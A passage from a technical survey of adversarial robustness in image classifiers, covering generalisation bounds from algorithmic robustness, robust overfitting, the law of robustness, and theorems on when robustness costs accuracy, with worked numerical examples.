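| A particular input is not robust | One confirmed counterexample | Failed proof, answer "unknown", small certificate |
| Adversarial risk below a limit | Certified accuracy on held-out data, with an allowance for sampling error | Accuracy under attack, which can only show that the risk is too high |
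| Scores change by at most δ, or by L per unit of distance | Proof of that property, or an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant | Proof that the label is stable |
| Correct under all but a fraction ρ of the noise | Enough independent draws per input, with a confidence bound | Average accuracy under noise |
| High average accuracy under noise | One random draw for each of many held-out inputs | Accuracy on correctly labelled inputs only |
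| Low loss in a Wasserstein ball with an average budget | A certificate for that ball, such as Sinha and colleagues' | Attacks that give every input the same limit |
| Low error at a new hospital or with a new camera | Labelled data from the new setting | Any result for small perturbations of the old data |

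## Three links between robustness and generalisation from a sample

Held-out data can show whether a robustness property extends beyond the training sample, but not why it does or doesn't. One popular idea is that robustness itself makes a model generalise, and two of the papers below have "robustness implies generalization" in their titles. People easily confuse three different statements here:

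- If a learning algorithm's loss hardly varies within small regions of the input space, its training loss is close to its true loss.
- A network can withstand attacks on almost all of its training inputs but far fewer new ones, so adversarial risk has a generalisation gap of its own.
- A model that fits noisy labels and also changes smoothly with its input must have a very large number of parameters.

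### Loss that varies little within cells

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, define robustness as a property of a learning algorithm. Divide the set of all labelled examples into K cells before drawing the training sample. The algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, for every training example s and every possible example z in the same cell,

|L(s) − L(z)| ≤ ε,

where L is the loss of the model that the algorithm learns from the sample. Here ε limits a change in the loss. It is not the size of a perturbation, and it may depend on the sample.

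If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

|true loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M·√((2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(1/δ))/n).

The proof separates two sources of error:

1. Suppose that each cell's share of the training sample equals its true probability. The training loss and the true loss can then differ only because the loss varies within cells, which contributes at most ε.
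2. In a real sample, the shares differ from the probabilities. Correcting them changes the average loss by at most M times the sum of the absolute differences.
3. The probability that this sum reaches λ is at most 2ᴷ·exp(−nλ²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the bound.

With K = 100, n = 10,000, 95% confidence and a loss of at most 1, the square root is √(144.6/10,000), or about 0.12.

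This bounds the gap between training error and true error, but both can still be high. A classifier that always outputs 0 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and only two cells, one for each true label, because its 0–1 loss is constant within each cell. Its training error is therefore a good estimate of its true error, even if both are 50%.

The margin connects adversarial robustness to generalisation. Suppose a two-class model gives every input within a distance γ of a training input the same label it gives that training input. Xu and Mannor divide the input space into cells narrower than γ, then split each cell by true label. Any example in the same cell as a training example then has the same true label and the same prediction, so the two have equal loss and ε is 0.

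Suppose the training inputs in the threshold example are 1, 3, 4.4, 6.6, 8 and 9. The classifier that switches at 6 labels all of them correctly, and its margin is 0.6, the distance from its boundary to the nearest input, 6.6. Covering the interval from 0 to 10 takes 17 pieces narrower than 0.6, which makes 34 cells with two labels. With six examples, the sampling term is 2.98, which is useless as a bound on an error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1.

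More examples solve this problem in one dimension, but inputs with many dimensions would need far too many. Cutting each of d coordinates into m parts produces mᵈ cells. Even with m = 2, the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture give more than 10⁹²⁴ cells, and keeping the sampling term at 0.12 takes about 100 examples per cell. Making the cells as narrow as the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 would take about 32 parts per coordinate. Stability within 8/255 of the training pictures therefore has little bearing on new pictures, which almost never match a training picture that closely in every pixel.

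### Counting only the occupied cells

Xu and Mannor left it as an open problem to reduce the dependence on K. Later work showed that no bound can improve on √K for every data distribution. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, got around this by using the sample itself. If T is the number of cells that contain at least one training example, their sampling term is

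B·[(√2 + 1)·√(T·ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T·ln(2K/δ)/n],

where B is the highest loss of the trained model. K now appears only inside a logarithm.

If 10,000 examples occupy only 10 of a million cells, then with B = 1 and 95% confidence, the new term is 0.35 and the old one is 11.8. But if there are only 100 cells and the examples occupy all of them, the new term is 0.86 and the old one is 0.12, so the new bound helps only when most cells are empty. Kawaguchi and colleagues argue that most cells are commonly empty because real data tend to concentrate in a small part of the input space. They prove that if the cells' probabilities fall off fast enough, T grows only like a power of ln n, however large K is.

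The logarithm of K still grows in proportion to the dimension. It is about 2,130 for the CIFAR-10 grid with two parts per coordinate, so with 10,000 examples the term exceeds 1 even if all the examples fall into one cell. Coarser cells reduce K but usually increase ε.

### Replacing the worst cell by an average

With the 0–1 loss, ε is often 1, its largest possible value. It equals 1 if, in even one cell, the model labels a training example correctly and another possible example wrongly. Than, Phan and Vu (2024) prove in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* that when the classes overlap, this happens even with the best possible classifier, however the cells are chosen.

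They therefore replace ε with quantities that they compute in each cell for one trained model and then average, weighting each cell by its share of the training sample. One version uses the largest variation of the loss in each cell, and another uses the average variation. A third drops the training loss and uses the model's true average loss in each occupied cell.

The table shows these quantities without the sampling term. For the threshold classifier, the sample is large and the cells have width 1, with boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and so on. Two cells, from 4.5 to 5.5 and from 5.5 to 6.5, contain both correct and wrong predictions. The other columns are for two of the 20 ImageNet networks that Than and colleagues tested with 10,000 cells.

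| Estimate of the true error | Threshold classifier | ResNet18 | Swin Transformer B V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error + largest variation in any occupied cell | 1.10 | 1.212 | 1.064 |
| Training error + largest variation per cell, averaged | 0.30 | 1.212 | 1.061 |
| Training error + average variation per cell, averaged | 0.20 | 0.602 | 0.270 |
| True average loss in occupied cells | 0.10 | 0.310 | 0.163 |
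| Actual error (validation error for the networks) | 0.10 | 0.302 | 0.159 |

Averaging over cells hardly improves the estimates for the networks if each cell is scored by its worst case, because nearly every cell contains both right and wrong predictions. The estimates become informative only when the variation within cells is averaged too. With the sampling term included, the average-variation bound is 0.917 for ResNet18 and 0.551 for the Swin Transformer, both below 1 and therefore not vacuous.

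However, these bounds contain quantities that depend on the unknown data distribution, and Than and colleagues estimated those quantities using 50,000 validation images. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to the same images, gives the error of a fixed network to within 0.7 percentage points at the same 99% confidence. The bounds may help explain why a network generalises, but they are a poor way to measure its error. The version that works also uses average stability in large cells, which is quite different from stability under the worst small perturbation.

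### The robust generalisation gap

The robust generalisation gap is the adversarial risk on the whole distribution minus the adversarial error on the training sample. It can differ from the ordinary gap, as it does in the threshold example with six training inputs. With shifts of up to 0.5, an attacker can move 4.4 up to 4.9 and 6.6 down to 6.1, but neither crosses the classifier's boundary at 6, so the clean and adversarial training errors are both zero. On the whole distribution, the clean error is 0.10 and the adversarial risk is 0.15. The ordinary gap is therefore 0.10 and the robust gap is 0.15.

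The perfect classifier, which switches at 5, also has zero clean and adversarial training error. Its clean gap is zero but its robust gap is 0.10, because the sample happens to contain no input within 0.5 of the true boundary. Adversarial training on this sample cannot distinguish between the two classifiers, because any threshold above 4.9 and up to 6.1 has zero adversarial training error.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

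The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of training examples needed to reach a given level of performance. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) uses "sample complexity gap" to mean the extra examples needed to reach the same performance under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this gap can grow with the input dimension d.

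In the main model, the label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the input is normally distributed around y·θ with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The vector θ has length √d, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). One training example (x, y) is then enough to achieve a clean error of at most 1% with high probability. The classifier has weights w = y·x and predicts the sign of w·x′ for a new input x′.

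For ℓ∞ perturbations of a fixed size ε up to 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough. At the highest noise level in the model, every learning algorithm given fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has an expected adversarial risk of almost 1/2, which a constant classifier can match.

This is because an ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument. Noise in the weights largely cancels in the score of a clean input but adds up in this sum. For example, suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is −1 or 1, and σ is 5. With weights from one example, the score for the correct class averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean errors are rare. But an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,200, which causes an error about half the time. Averaging four examples halves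 the noise in the weights, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,400 and errors are rare again.

The gap can disappear for other data. In a second model, every coordinate is −1 or 1 and agrees with the class only slightly more often than not. One example again suffices for clean accuracy, while the number linear classifiers need to withstand attacks can grow almost as fast as √d. But rounding every coordinate to −1 or 1 before classifying removes small perturbations, so one example is then enough for robustness too. Most pixels in MNIST digits are almost black or white, and adding such a rounding step to an MNIST network gave nearly the best robustness known at the time for ε = 0.1.

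Schmidt and colleagues also showed the gap on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network classified attacked training images almost perfectly, but was only 47% accurate on attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the network's robustness that failed to generalise.

### Robust overfitting

When training continues after an ordinary network has fitted its sample, its test performance usually keeps improving, or at least does not suffer. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, the test error under attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% while the training error under attack kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets.

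| Dataset | ℓ∞ attack, lowest error | ℓ∞ attack, final error | ℓ2 attack, lowest error | ℓ2 attack, final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

Early stopping reduced error as much as several years of new methods had. TRADES, then one of the best training algorithms, had a reported error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, about the same as plain PGD training with early stopping. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They used the test set to pick the lowest errors in the table, so those figures are slightly optimistic. In practice, one would use a separate validation set to decide when to stop.

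Larger networks did better but still overfitted. Neither weight penalties nor Mixup beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled data beat it at some points during training, but the results fluctuated a lot.

Researchers still do not agree on an explanation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that on CIFAR-10 the problem is mild for perturbations up to 2/255 and gets worse as the limit rises to 8/255. Earlier explanations focused on the losses of individual training examples or on label noise, and this paper adds one based on how features relate to the classes.

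A network can also fit its training data under attack without robust overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer can reach almost zero adversarial training loss and still have a small adversarial test error. This requires the signal in the data to be strong enough relative to the noise and the size of the perturbations, and the guarantee fails beyond a certain perturbation size.

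### Data or capacity

A large robust gap could result from too little data or from networks unsuited to robust learning. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the main cause is too little data.

They first prove that the sample complexity gap can be exponential in d. In their construction, the first d − 1 coordinates are each −1 or 1 at random, and an arbitrary rule φ assigns a label to every combination of them. The last coordinate is tiny but has the same sign as the label, so reading its sign gives perfect clean accuracy without any training. But an attacker can set it to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn φ, and it can do no better than chance on combinations missing from the sample.

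With 50,000 training examples, 23 dimensions are enough to prevent robust learning. The sample covers at most 1.2% of the roughly 4.2 million combinations, so the adversarial risk, averaged over all possible rules φ, is at least 49.4%. For each rule, a classifier that rounds the large coordinates and applies φ is perfectly accurate and robust, but no algorithm can find it from so few examples.

CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the pictures vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what remained was about 85% accurate on test pictures. A robust classifier cannot use directions with so little variance, because a small perturbation can overwhelm the differences between pictures along them. The 16 directions with the most variance contain about 72% of it. An ordinary network that used only these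 fitted the training pictures almost perfectly but was 43% accurate on test pictures.

The main experiments trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. With total computation held constant, each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points to certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. More computation without more data helped much less. One network reached 61.7%. At 5 points per doubling, reaching 90% would take about 50 times as much data, and probably more, since the gains from extra data shrank at high accuracy on MNIST.

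The 1-Lipschitz networks had enough capacity at this scale, since they could fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly with large certified radii, but they did much worse on test images. The same architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss function. Prach and Lampert acknowledge that a network with enough capacity for 50,000 images may be too small for 50 times as many.

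### Fitting noise smoothly takes many parameters

Network size is the subject of the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved for regression with squared loss. In this law, a robust function is one with a small Lipschitz constant, the quantity used in Lipschitz certificates. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the part of the variance of the labels that the inputs cannot explain. No predictor can have a true loss below σ². If a function f with p parameters has a training loss of at most σ² − ε on n examples in d dimensions, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order

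(ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about nd.

A dataset the size of CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 examples in d = 3,072 dimensions. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor ε/σ, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters, 10 for one with 1.5 million, and 1 for one with 154 million.

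The law holds for every function in the class at once, so the training method doesn't matter. It does need three assumptions:

- **Noise.** The noise level must be positive. Otherwise, even a small class could contain a smooth function that fits the data perfectly.
- **Isoperimetry.** Every function with Lipschitz constant L must stay close to its mean, with a deviation of t or more having probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Suitably scaled Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere satisfy this. The data may also be a mixture of such distributions.
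- **Bounded parameters.** The parameters must not be extremely large, and small changes in them must have small effects on the function. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that breaks the law with a single enormous parameter.

The proof is easiest to follow for labels that are −1 or 1 at random:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry it cannot be near −1 on a large part of the input space and near 1 on another. One of the two regions has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
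2. About half of the n examples need an output in that region. The probability that this one function fits the whole sample is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A class of N functions has at most N times that chance of containing one that fits. For p bounded parameters, ln N is roughly p, up to a logarithm. A fit is therefore unlikely unless p is at least of the order nd/L².

A smooth function with enough parameters can fit the training data and still be useless on new data. Bubeck and Sellke give an example with inputs on a sphere, where random points are almost always at least a distance of 1 apart. They place a smooth bump of radius 1 around each training input, with a height equal to the input's label. The resulting function uses n(d + 1) parameters, fits every label and has a bounded Lipschitz constant. But a new random input almost always falls outside all the bumps, so the function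 outputs 0 there, whatever the true label.

Bubeck and Sellke also derive a generalisation bound from the same argument. For functions with Lipschitz constant L, the gap between true and training loss is at most of the order L·√(p/(nd)), plus smaller terms. With L = 1, 1.5 million parameters and a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this is about 0.1, while the bound without smoothness, √(p/n), is about 5.5. So smoothness helps a model generalise if the model has far fewer than nd parameters, at least under the law's assumptions.

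They also compare the law with real networks. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust with between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The law predicts 1 to 10 million if the digits have an effective dimension of 15 to 150. For ImageNet it predicts at least 10 to 100 billion, more than any robust network had in 2021. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, since the law concerns training loss and ℓ2 smoothness, while the experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert's networks already fit the training data smoothly but still fail on test data, so adding parameters alone is unlikely to be enough there.

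### Extensions of the law and the robust gap

Much recent work relaxes the assumption of isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers all bounded data distributions and, for n samples in d dimensions, gives a lower bound proportional to n^(1/d), regardless of the number of parameters. In one dimension, the bound grows in proportion to the sample size. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound is almost constant.

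*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the factor √(nd/p) to inputs with heavier tails, such as independent Laplace-distributed coordinates. The result holds when the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For much larger models, the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant falls to the order of n√d/p, which proves only that a smooth fit needs at least about n√d parameters. At CIFAR-10's dimension, that is 55 parameters per example instead of 3,072.

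The original conjecture concerned two-layer networks with weights of any size. Peter reports that Shmalo proved it in July 2026, up to one logarithmic factor, for all continuous piecewise-linear activations. Peter also cites a result on random-feature models, networks in which only the last layer is trained. In the setting studied, these models remain sensitive to small input changes however many parameters they have. So although a smooth fit to noisy data requires enough parameters, having enough does not guarantee one.

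Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust generalisation a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, make a start on it with a short argument. If f has Lipschitz constant L and an attacker can move inputs by up to ρ, each prediction changes by at most Lρ. The adversarial training loss is therefore at most (√(training loss) + Lρ)². The true adversarial loss is at least σ², so

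robust gap ≥ σ² − (√(training loss) + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.04, a training loss of 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the robust gap is at least 0.04 − 0.15² = 0.0175. Making f smoother raises this lower bound, because the adversarial training loss falls while the true loss cannot fall below the noise. With ρ = 0, the same argument gives a clean gap of at least 0.03. The inequality therefore mainly reflects ordinary overfitting to noise, which smoothness does not prevent.

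More and colleagues then combine it with an upper bound on the robust gap of smooth functions. A function that fits below the noise level has a large gap, but smooth functions cannot have a large gap if the sample is big enough, so the function cannot be very smooth. This again gives a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d). For functions with a small adversarial loss, a more detailed bound also depends on ρ. However, the argument works only if n^(−1/d) is small, and getting it down to 0.1 takes 10ᵈ examples. The argument also doesn't involve the number of parameters, which is central to Bubeck and Sellke's law. Most of Bubeck and Sellke's open problem therefore remains unsolved.

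### Why none of these links is an equivalence

The results differ in what they are about, which limits how far anyone can combine them.

| Result | Subject | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Mannor, Kawaguchi and colleagues | A learning algorithm and its losses within cells | Theorem for any data distribution |
| Than and colleagues | One trained model | Theorem, with terms that must be estimated from extra data |
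| Schmidt and colleagues, Prach and Lampert on sample complexity | Every learning algorithm, on specially constructed data | Theorem |
| Rice and colleagues | Networks from adversarial training | Experiment |
| Bubeck and Sellke, Peter | Every function in a class, including any trained network in it | Theorem, if the function fits noise and the inputs are suitably distributed |

A classifier can generalise without being adversarially robust. In Prach and Lampert's construction, a classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate has zero error on both the training sample and new data, but an attacker can flip every prediction with a tiny change to the input. Bubeck and Sellke's bump function withstands small attacks at every training input but fails on almost all new inputs.

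Xu and Mannor prove that a weakened form of their algorithmic robustness, a different property from adversarial robustness, is necessary and sufficient for an algorithm's training loss to approach its true loss as the sample grows. Low adversarial risk is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The constant classifier generalises in this sense, although its adversarial risk is 0.50 in the threshold example.

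Adversarial risk is never lower than clean error, so low adversarial risk on the whole distribution guarantees low clean error there. But establishing that adversarial risk is low already requires generalising from a sample, and insisting on low adversarial risk may rule out the most accurate classifier, even with unlimited data.

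## When adversarial robustness costs accuracy

An exact identity shows where a conflict between the two could come from. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the adversarial risk into two parts:

adversarial risk = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but has a decision boundary within distance ε of it. In the threshold example, inputs from 5.5 to 6.5 are within 0.5 of the boundary at 6. The classifier mislabels those below 6, so only those from 6 to 6.5 count towards the boundary error. The adversarial risk is therefore 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

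The identity alone doesn't imply a trade-off. Moving the threshold from 6 to 5.5 lowers the clean error to 0.05 and leaves the boundary error at 0.05. Moving it to 5 lowers the clean error to 0 but raises the boundary error to 0.10, so the sum stays at 0.10. The perfect classifier therefore ties with every other threshold between 4.5 and 5.5 for the lowest adversarial risk.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example with a severe trade-off. Inputs are uniformly distributed on an interval, and the true label alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes of width ε. The correct classifier has no clean error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its adversarial risk is 1. A classifier that always outputs 1 has a clean error of 0.5 and no boundary error, so its adversarial risk is 0.5. The trade-off depends on judging altered inputs by their original labels, as the corrupted-instance definition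 does, because the correct classifier has zero risk under the error-region definition.

Their training method, TRADES, gives each part of the identity its own term in the loss. The first is the ordinary loss on the clean input, and the second penalises the largest difference an attack can produce between the network's outputs on the clean and altered inputs. In the striped example, a very weak penalty leads to the correct classifier and a very strong one leads to the constant classifier.

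### A proof that the cost can be unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which robustness costs accuracy however much data the learner has:

- The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability.
- The first feature equals y with probability p, which is at least 1/2, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

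A single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but the average of all d weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. If η is at least 3/√d, the sign of this average matches the label more than 99% of the time. When d = 10,000, η = 0.03 is enough.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by 2η towards the wrong class moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The first feature is −1 or 1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

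The theorem states that a classifier with a clean error of at most δ has an accuracy under this attack of at most δ·p/(1 − p). To prove it, let e₁ be the error rate on clean inputs whose first feature matches the label, and e₂ the error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is misleading. Then

clean error = p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂.

Take an input with label 1 and first feature 1. After the attack, it looks like a clean input with label −1 and a misleading first feature. The answer 1 is correct for the attacked input and wrong for the clean one it resembles. The classifier therefore gets attacked inputs of this kind right exactly as often as it gets their clean counterparts wrong. Applying the same argument to the other cases gives

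accuracy under attack = p·e₂ + (1 − p)·e₁.

Because p is at least 1/2, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. To reach 19%, it must make all its errors on the 5% of inputs with a misleading first feature, which makes e₂ = 0.20. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Compared with that classifier, the one with 99% clean accuracy gains four percentage points of clean accuracy and loses at least 76 points of robust accuracy.

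Ordinary training gains the extra four percentage points of clean accuracy at the expense of robustness. For support vector machines (linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss), Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and under 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p in both cases.

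The attack in this problem usually makes the other label more probable, given everything the classifier can observe. Small changes to a photograph seldom make another label more probable to a human viewer, so the theorem may not describe image classification. Tsipras and colleagues reply that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, a real network may get its accuracy from brittle features. Robust training then stops the network from using these features, and its accuracy falls.

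In their experiments, an ordinary network was 92.20% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 lowered this to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%, respectively. On MNIST, training against changes of 0.1 left clean accuracy almost the same (99.36%, compared with 99.31% for an ordinary network), while training against changes of 0.3 lowered it to 97.37%.

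### Well-separated classes

The two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' problem overlap because normally distributed features can take any value. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* whether image classes are close enough to each other to cause the same trade-off. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart.

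For such data, a classifier can have no clean error and no adversarial risk at radius r. It does this by assigning each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a move of less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the prediction stays the same.

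Yang and colleagues then measured ℓ∞ distances in four image datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One of the datasets was Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with broader classes.

| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Attack limit ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
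| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than 2ε, although Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. The MNIST digits are also far enough apart for the more usual limit of 0.3, but not for 0.4, which is enough to turn two training digits of different classes into the same image.

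This is good evidence that overlap between classes doesn't force the loss of accuracy on these datasets, but it doesn't show that training can avoid the loss. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible image of a class, and a learner has only a sample. A test picture of a cat can be at least 0.22 from every training picture of a dog and still be closer to one of them than to any training picture of a cat. Images that nobody collected could also include closer pairs from different classes. Prach and Lampert's construction showed that a perfect robust classifier may exist even when no algorithm can find it from the available data.

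Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods in their experiments had large gaps between training and test accuracy, both with and without attacks. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gaps for two of these methods and improved both kinds of test accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current methods and is not inherent. The experiments support the claim about current methods for those tested, but the improvement from dropout falls well short of showing that the whole loss of accuracy can be avoided.

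### The lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach

If two inputs with different labels are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the same point. Any label a classifier assigns to that point is wrong for at least one of them. Counting such pairs gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier.

In the threshold example, we can pair each input x from 4 up to 5 with the input x + 1. The first has label 0, the second has label 1, and a perturbation can move both to x + 0.5. Any classifier therefore fails on at least one member of each pair. The lower and upper members each make up a tenth of the data, so no classifier has an adversarial risk below 0.10, which is the perfect classifier's risk.

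Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog proved that the best bound of this kind is always exact for two classes. If the classes are equally common,

lowest adversarial risk = ½·(1 − D).

D is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when the inputs of one class are paired one-to-one with those of the other. Finding it is an optimal-transport problem with a cost of 1 for a move longer than 2ε and 0 for any other move. In the threshold example, only a fifth of the inputs with label 0 are within 1 of an input with label 1, so D is 0.8 and the formula gives 0.10 again.

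For a finite sample, the König–Egerváry theorem on matchings explains why a classifier can reach the bound. Two examples with different labels conflict if an attacker can move them to the same point, and a classifier must fail on at least one example in every conflicting pair. The theorem states that the smallest set of examples containing at least one from every conflicting pair is as large as the largest set of conflicting pairs that share no examples. A classifier can ignore the examples in the first set and correctly classify every point an attacker can move the rest to, because no two of the remaining examples conflict.

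When D is 0, no classifier does better than chance. Pydi and Jog prove that, for classes in a bounded region, D is 0 exactly when the W∞ distance between them is at most 2ε. In the threshold example, that distance is 5, so D is 0 once ε reaches 2.5.

Both groups computed the bound for pairs of image classes. For two CIFAR-10 classes, Pydi and Jog found that the bound stays at zero up to an ℓ∞ limit of 40/255, five times the usual limit. Bhagoji and colleagues used an ℓ2 limit and compared the bound with adversarially trained networks on 2,000 training images from each of two classes. The networks did worse than the bound, and training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging once the limit exceeded 1.5.

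A bound of zero on a sample is weak evidence about the whole distribution, because a finite set of pictures leaves most of the space empty. Pydi and Jog therefore also replaced each picture with a cloud of Gaussian noise. With perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 3, the bound for CIFAR-10 rose from 0 to 0.25 when the standard deviation of the noise was half the average distance between pictures of the two classes. The amount of noise was arbitrary, so 0.25 isn't an estimate of the true limit for photographs, but the increase shows how much the bound depends on what lies between the sampled pictures.

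### When the most robust classifier is a different one

Minimizing adversarial risk requires giving up accuracy only if every classifier with the lowest adversarial risk has a higher clean error than the most accurate classifier. A lower bound on adversarial risk doesn't imply this. In the threshold example, the most accurate classifier reaches the bound, so it minimizes both clean error and adversarial risk.

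Bhagoji and colleagues show when adversarial robustness costs accuracy for two normally distributed classes with opposite means and the same covariance. The best classifier is linear at every attack limit. If the attacker's norm matches the shape of the classes, as with a Euclidean ball and equal variance in all directions, the same classifier is best with and without an attack. Robey and colleagues' theorem on probabilistic robustness uses this case. With an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can erase any feature whose mean is no larger than ε. The most robust classifier ignores such features, although they improve accuracy on clean inputs.

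For example, suppose there are 101 independent features with variance 1. One has mean 2y and the other hundred have mean 0.2y, and ε is 0.2.

| Classifier | Clean error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, uses all 101 features | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Most robust, uses only the strong feature | 2.3% | 3.6% |

This is a milder form of Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off. It too remains with unlimited data.

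### Why small errors are close to most random strings

Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial risk, but the robustness of an imperfect one can still be limited. Diochnos and colleagues proved such a limit for inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits. If a classifier has a clean error of 0.01 and n is large, an attacker can raise the error to 0.5 by flipping fewer than 1.17√n bits. With n = 10,000 this is about 117 bits, a little over 1% of the string. Twice as many flips raise the error to 0.99. The bound that holds for every n is weaker, at 1.52√n flips for an error of 0.5.

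The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality about Hamming balls. A Hamming ball contains all the strings within some number of flips of a central string. Among all sets of strings with a given probability, it has the fewest strings close to it, so it is the hardest error region to reach.

Let the centre be the string of 10,000 zeros. The number of ones in a random string has mean 5,000 and standard deviation √n/2 = 50. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones have up to about 4,884, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, so 116 flips are enough to take any of them into the error region. For any other error region of the same size, at least half of all strings are also that close. In general, raising the error from μ to μ′ takes about

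(√n/2)·(Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) flips.

Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this result, because a lower clean error raises the limit, though only slowly. Reducing the clean error from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of flips for an error of 0.5 from about 116 to about 238. If the clean error is zero, there is no error region to reach.

Diochnos and colleagues state that their result doesn't cover the distributions that produce images. Almost every random string is close to any set that contains 1% of them, because the strings are spread evenly over the space. Photographs fill only a tiny part of pixel space and may form groups that are far apart. If a network's errors all lie in one group, small changes to images in the other groups may not produce those errors. The limit could still apply to images if a smooth function generated them from random strings or Gaussian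 vectors, since small changes to the input would then produce small changes to the image. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives limits for other data from the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

### Realistic and unrealistic perturbations

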